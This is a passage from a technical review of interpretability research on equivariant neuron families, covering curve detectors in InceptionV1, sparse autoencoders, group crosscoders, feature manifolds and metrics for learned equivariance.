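Here ρ(x) is the matrix that rearranges the five vectors as x rearranges the objects, a is a vector shared by the whole family, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If g⋆x replaces x, the neuron for (b, b′) has the activation that the neuron for (ρ(g⁻¹)b, b′) had before. This change permutes the activations within the family, just as rotating a curve permutes those of the curve detectors.

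To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, running the idealised network once gives the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others on every input. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than that difference. This guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, although the proven minimum may then be lower.

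They trained 100 networks on S₅. Running a network on every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while the proof took 0.75 seconds, about a third as long. The gap should widen for larger groups, because the time needed to try every input grows with the cube of the group's size, while the time needed for the proof grows with its square.

The program proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks, but it proved nothing for about half. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4 percent. The networks' actual accuracy averaged 100 percent to the nearest percent, so the low guarantees came from failures in the explanation.

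Wu and colleagues found two defects that together affected 45 percent of the networks. In some, the vector a varied within a family, and in others the family lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Either defect prevents the proof of symmetry, and the guarantees for these networks were close to zero. For the remaining 55 percent, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. In these networks at least, one short account could no longer cover a family with missing members.

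The study also shows that a plausible explanation can easily pass the usual tests even when it is false. Two earlier teams had explained networks trained on this task in different ways. Wu and colleagues turned one of those explanations into a proof, but the proof guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. Experiments that altered a network's internal activity still seemed to support this explanation, even for a network in which it could not be true.

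### Where the aim of full explanation stands

Complete explanations are rare even for very small networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks trained on algorithmic tasks and studied at the Alignment Research Center. The largest one that researchers there believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters (weights and constants). A substantial effort to understand one with 432 parameters failed. Hilton cites work on group operations as an earlier attempt at full understanding, and argues that the field has neglected slightly complex networks in favour of partly understanding enormous ones.

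Interpretability teams at two large companies have meanwhile moved away from the goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediately practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the company increasingly needs to catch and explain misbehaviour in its current models, whose written reasoning may reveal less and less of what they compute.

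Cammarata, who co-wrote the equivariance article, has become more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports retraining InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99 to 100 percent are in the new version. Cammarata calls it the first non-trivial network that "I feel I mostly understand". The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what a person counts as interpretable, which is a much weaker standard than proof.

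If Cammarata is right, we may be able to explain the late layers because each neuron makes sense on its own, whether or not it belongs to a family. Cammarata also proposes using AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at large scale. If agents made a full analysis almost as easy as a check, families would save little labour, though they would still make the finished explanation shorter.

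## Whether the copies are exact, complete and easy to find

Olah and colleagues acknowledge two problems with natural families. Finding them took the researchers a lot of work going through neurons, and a shared description of a family would hide small exceptions or differences in wiring that one member may have. They mention missing members only in passing, but later work has revealed more about those than about either of the other problems.

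### Gaps in the curve family

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave two large gaps at the top of the circle of orientations and smaller ones at the bottom. The gaps exist partly because the layer also has "double curve" detectors, neurons that respond to curves at two very different orientations. These neurons may carry information about orientations that the ten curve detectors miss, though they aren't rotated copies of them.

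Gorton suspected superposition and looked for the missing detectors with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the image, and b is a constant. Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that pattern in x. Training penalises the sum of these strengths, so most of them are zero for any given input. A pattern can involve many neurons, so a feature need not match any single neuron.

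Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, using activations from ten places in each ImageNet photograph. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the neurons with 5-by-5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated, and gave the dictionary eight times as many features as neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to drawn curves at orientations where no neuron did.

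An autoencoder split one double curve detector, neuron 359, mainly into two single-curve features, one for each orientation, and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature came from a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This fits the suspicion, but the evidence comes from only three autoencoders and one neuron.

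Neuron 376 in mixed3b, a boundary detector that prefers fur on one side, also split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the Circuits researchers had been unable to categorise, turned out to help detect brightness gradients at several orientations, among other things. Some neurons that seemed to belong to no equivariant family may therefore partly represent members of such families. Gorton gives these examples in a very early report and does not try to show how common such cases are.

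The result supports the symmetry, because a family with gaps can't satisfy the permutation equation and these features fill some of the gaps. But it is also evidence against treating the single neuron as the unit of that symmetry. If neuron 359 detects two curves, its incoming weights should be roughly the sum of two curve templates at different angles, and no rotation of one template would reproduce them. A neuron-by-neuron analysis would have to treat it as an exception. Both halves can be placed in the family if the analysis uses features instead, but this requires training another network and trusting its dictionary. Gorton studied what the new features respond to, not how they are wired, so we don't know whether their weights repeat as those of the original ten do.

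### Automating the search

Sparse autoencoders find features but don't sort them into families. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, proposed a way to do both at once for mixed3b. It works as follows:

1. Turn each photograph to 16 angles, 22.5 degrees apart, and mirror each version, which gives 32 images.
2. Choose a place in the original photograph, favouring places with strong activity, and find the same place in the other 31 images. Record the layer's activations there. With 480 neurons, this gives 32 blocks of 480 numbers.
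3. Train a network, the group crosscoder, to predict all 32 blocks from the original image's block alone, using few features at a time.

Each feature's dictionary entry then has 32 blocks, one for each transformation. For a feature that detects curves at 0 degrees, the block for a 22.5-degree turn describes how the layer responds to a curve at 22.5 degrees, and so on around the circle. A feature for curves at 90 degrees should have the same blocks, shifted by four places. Gorton therefore measures the similarity of features i and j as

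S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g·dⱼ),

where g reorders the blocks of dⱼ without changing their contents. The cosine is 1 when two entries point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two curve features get a high score whatever their orientations, because one of the 32 reorderings lines them up.

Gorton then used UMAP, a method that places similar items close together on a plane. The clusters largely matched the families that the Circuits researchers had proposed for this layer. One cluster held detectors for corners and divots, arranged roughly from angular to curved. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer showed structure within families, but the boundaries between families were less obvious. However, Gorton compared the ordinary autoencoder's features using the plain cosine, which can't line up curves at different angles, so the clearer clusters may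 be due as much to the similarity measure as to the training.

The blocks also show the symmetry of a single feature. A curve feature's blocks match only after a full turn, while a line feature's blocks also match after half a turn. An analyst can see this in the dictionary without drawing any test images.

This could save much of the work of inspecting neurons, but the study covers one layer, and Gorton judged the clusters by eye. Gorton doesn't report how many of the hand-found families the method missed. The analyst also has to choose the transformations in advance, and Gorton leaves scale and hue to future work. Most importantly for circuit analysis, the method compares activity, not weights, so it can suggest which features belong together but can't confirm that they have the same wiring.

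### A family as samples from a continuous set

If a dictionary can keep adding curve features between the known ones, the number of curve features may depend more on the dictionary than on the network. Perhaps InceptionV1 represents a continuous circle of orientations, and the ten neurons are arbitrary samples from it. Researchers call such a continuous set of features a manifold.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun re-examined the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its dictionary consists of small groups of directions, called blocks, that switch on and off together. When they showed the network curves at many angles, each neuron and each autoencoder feature responded to only part of the range, while the activity of a single block changed smoothly through the whole rotation.

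Within the block they found components that vary at different rates. If θ is the curve's angle, some components follow cos θ and sin θ and repeat once per turn. Others follow cos 2θ and sin 2θ and repeat every 180 degrees, and there are faster ones as well. To see how this relates to the neurons, suppose that a neuron tuned to angle α responds with a sum of terms of the form cos k(θ − α), ignoring the clipping. Since

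cos k(θ − α) = cos kα · cos kθ + sin kα · sin kθ,

the neuron is just a weighted sum of the block's components. Members of the family then differ only in α. Turning the image by any angle mixes each cosine with its matching sine, as in steerable filters, so the symmetry would cover all rotations and not only the ten that permute the neurons.

Fel and colleagues suggest that detectors which repeat every 180 degrees read the second of these rates. The components are weaker evidence for a continuum than they may seem, because an analysis of the main directions of variation would find the same cosines and sines in ten identical, evenly spaced bumps. To some extent, the ring of copies and the continuous circle are two descriptions of the same activity. They differ more over gaps, since on the continuous view a gap is only a stretch of the circle where no neuron has its peak.

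The continuous view also changes how we should interpret the features that filled those gaps. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of when autoencoders capture a manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plainer account of this work, describes three outcomes. A dictionary may give every point on the manifold its own feature, or describe all the points with a few shared features that act as coordinates. The third outcome, which the researchers observed in real networks, is a mixture called dilution, in which features cover overlapping regions of different sizes. If the curve features are like this, counting them doesn't tell us how many curve detectors InceptionV1 has. A larger dictionary might also divide the same circle into more features without finding anything new. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling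 in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies a related problem.

Goodfire also grouped features by how they fire together and recovered whole manifolds in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A feature for cold weather fires at one end of one manifold, and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. This manifold looks like a family, but no simple operation on a text corresponds to moving along it, so it is more like the dog heads with different snout lengths than like the curves.

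### Measuring how exact the symmetry is

Inspecting neurons can't show how exact the symmetry is across a whole network, so other researchers have tried to put a number on it. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, turn the image by a tiny angle, run the network, turn the output back and measure how fast the result changes:

Lf(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ · f(gₜ · x)] at t = 0,

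where gₜ is a turn by the angle t. An equivariant function gives zero. The method can also divide the total error among the layers. Across hundreds of trained image models, larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant. Much of the error came from aliasing, in which detail too fine for a layer's grid shows up as a false coarser pattern.

To apply the formula, researchers have to decide how the output should turn. For image-like outputs, Gruver and colleagues rotate each map back but leave it with the same neuron. A perfect ring of curve detectors would therefore count as an error, as mirrored pairs would in Farzmahdi and colleagues' test.

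In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) search each layer for rotated copies of its neurons. They take a neuron's map for a rotated image and find the neuron whose map for the original image, once rotated, correlates with it best. They compare this score with an invariance score, which pairs each neuron only with itself. In the early layers of six ImageNet networks, the search found better matches than pairing each neuron with itself, as would be expected if the layers contained separate rotated copies. The gap was smaller in late layers. Four convolutional networks also scored higher in their intermediate layers than two networks without the usual convolutional design.

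This measure is the closest of these to the claim about neurons, but it is lenient. The best match among hundreds of candidates can be fairly good by chance, and several neurons can share the same partner, which a true permutation wouldn't allow. The measure also works only for quarter turns, so it can't test a family spaced at 36 degrees.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure equivariance without specifying how the activations should change. If a layer is equivariant, its activations for an image and for the rotated image determine each other exactly. Their normalised mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about each from the other, must therefore be 1. The researchers tested this on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. A filter that treats all four directions alike scored 1 for every quarter turn. A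 filter for left-right contrast scored 0.195 at 90 and 270 degrees but 1 at 180 degrees, where its output only changes sign.

Real activations are too varied for this calculation, so for trained networks they use centred kernel alignment, or CKA. One tabulates how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of images, does the same for the turned images and compares the two tables. If turning the images only permutes the neurons, or mixes them without changing lengths and angles, the tables agree and the score is 1. They tested networks that process sets of points in the plane, with these results (lower means more equivariant):

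| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained on rotated copies | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Trained without them | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The Lie derivative method, with its fixed assumption about the output, ranked the exactly equivariant network last. It ranked the untrained one first because that network's activations barely changed with any input. CKA ranked all four networks in the expected order. In a larger comparison across six tasks, with ten runs for each dataset and model, training on transformed copies raised the last layer's score in most cases, though not for colouring photographs.

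However, CKA can miss a loss of equivariance. When Schlesinger and colleagues coarsened a layer's maps, the true equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA stayed at about 0.999. A score of 1 is necessary for equivariance but doesn't prove it.

### Equivariant layers without copies

Even a layer that is exactly equivariant need not contain transformed copies. Take the four curve detectors at right angles, write their activations as a list a, and let P be the permutation that a quarter turn causes. Now replace the four neurons with four blends of them, Qa, where Q is a rotation in the space of activations. After a quarter turn the blends become

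QPa = (QPQ⁻¹)(Qa).

The new layer therefore changes just as predictably as the old one, and CKA gives both the same score. But QPQ⁻¹ is usually not a permutation, so the blends are no longer copies of each other, and each may respond to several orientations. A high score for a whole layer therefore doesn't show whether an analyst will find a family there.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) found networks that handle rotation differently. They trained small transformers, with about 51,000 parameters, to classify three-dimensional shapes given as lists of points. In a transformer, each point gathers information from the others, weighted by an attention score for each pair. The training data included a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. The networks learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size most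 easily, combinations of these less easily, and distortions that change angles least easily.

The networks were trained on rotations below 90 degrees but also largely handled rotations between 90 and 180 degrees. This may be because an attention score can depend on the inner product of two points' coordinates, which doesn't change when both points turn together. In a trained network, the pattern of attention stayed almost the same as the shape turned. For shifts, attention tended to focus on one landmark point, and the network seemed to subtract that point's position from the others. If every point moves by t, then (x + t) − (y + t) = x − y, so the shift cancels. When the researchers removed the connections that make this subtraction possible, a simplified network could no longer both ignore shifts and classify accurately.

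Neither mechanism needs a set of rotated or shifted detectors. The networks were small and processed points, not photographs, and the researchers did not intervene on the mechanisms in the full networks to confirm that they cause the behaviour. Still, an analyst who looked only for families of neurons would miss the symmetry in these networks.

### Why some symmetries appear and others do not

The training data offer part of an explanation. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a dataset has preferred orientations by training a classifier to tell the original examples from randomly rotated ones. If every orientation is equally common, no classifier can beat 50 percent. If every example is upright and the rotations are multiples of 90 degrees, the best possible accuracy is 87.5 percent, because a quarter of the rotated examples end up upright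 again. Standard collections of molecules and three-dimensional shapes had strongly preferred orientations.

Baseballs appear in photographs at any angle, but mugs usually have the handle at the side. Orientation can even determine the answer for handwritten digits, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Lawrence and colleagues proved for a simple kind of regression that training on rotated copies of the data can hurt performance even when the right answer doesn't depend on orientation, because it discards orientation clues that happen to correlate with the answer.

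In InceptionV1, this suggests that a layer should show a symmetry only if what it detects also occurs in transformed versions. That would fit the change from rotated families, such as curves, in early layers to mirrored pairs, such as dog snouts, in later ones. One could test the idea by running the classifier on small patches of photographs and then on larger ones. If the idea is right, accuracy should rise with patch size, as rotated families become rarer in later layers.

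An experiment by Bruintjes and colleagues suggests the same. They trained small networks on upright digits, on rotated digits with unchanged labels, and on rotated digits with each orientation treated as a separate category. The early and middle layers had about the same rotation equivariance in all three cases, and much of it apparently came from separate neurons that were rotated copies of each other. Upright digits already contain strokes in many directions, so rotating whole digits may have added little that was new to those layers.

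The width of the network may also matter. When Bruintjes and colleagues made a network up to eight times wider, its intermediate layers became less equivariant to shifts, though its final output was as invariant as before. They suggest that equivariant features arise from a need to compress. They did not repeat the test for rotation, but if the same holds there, families would be less orderly in wider networks, where an analyst most needs the saving.
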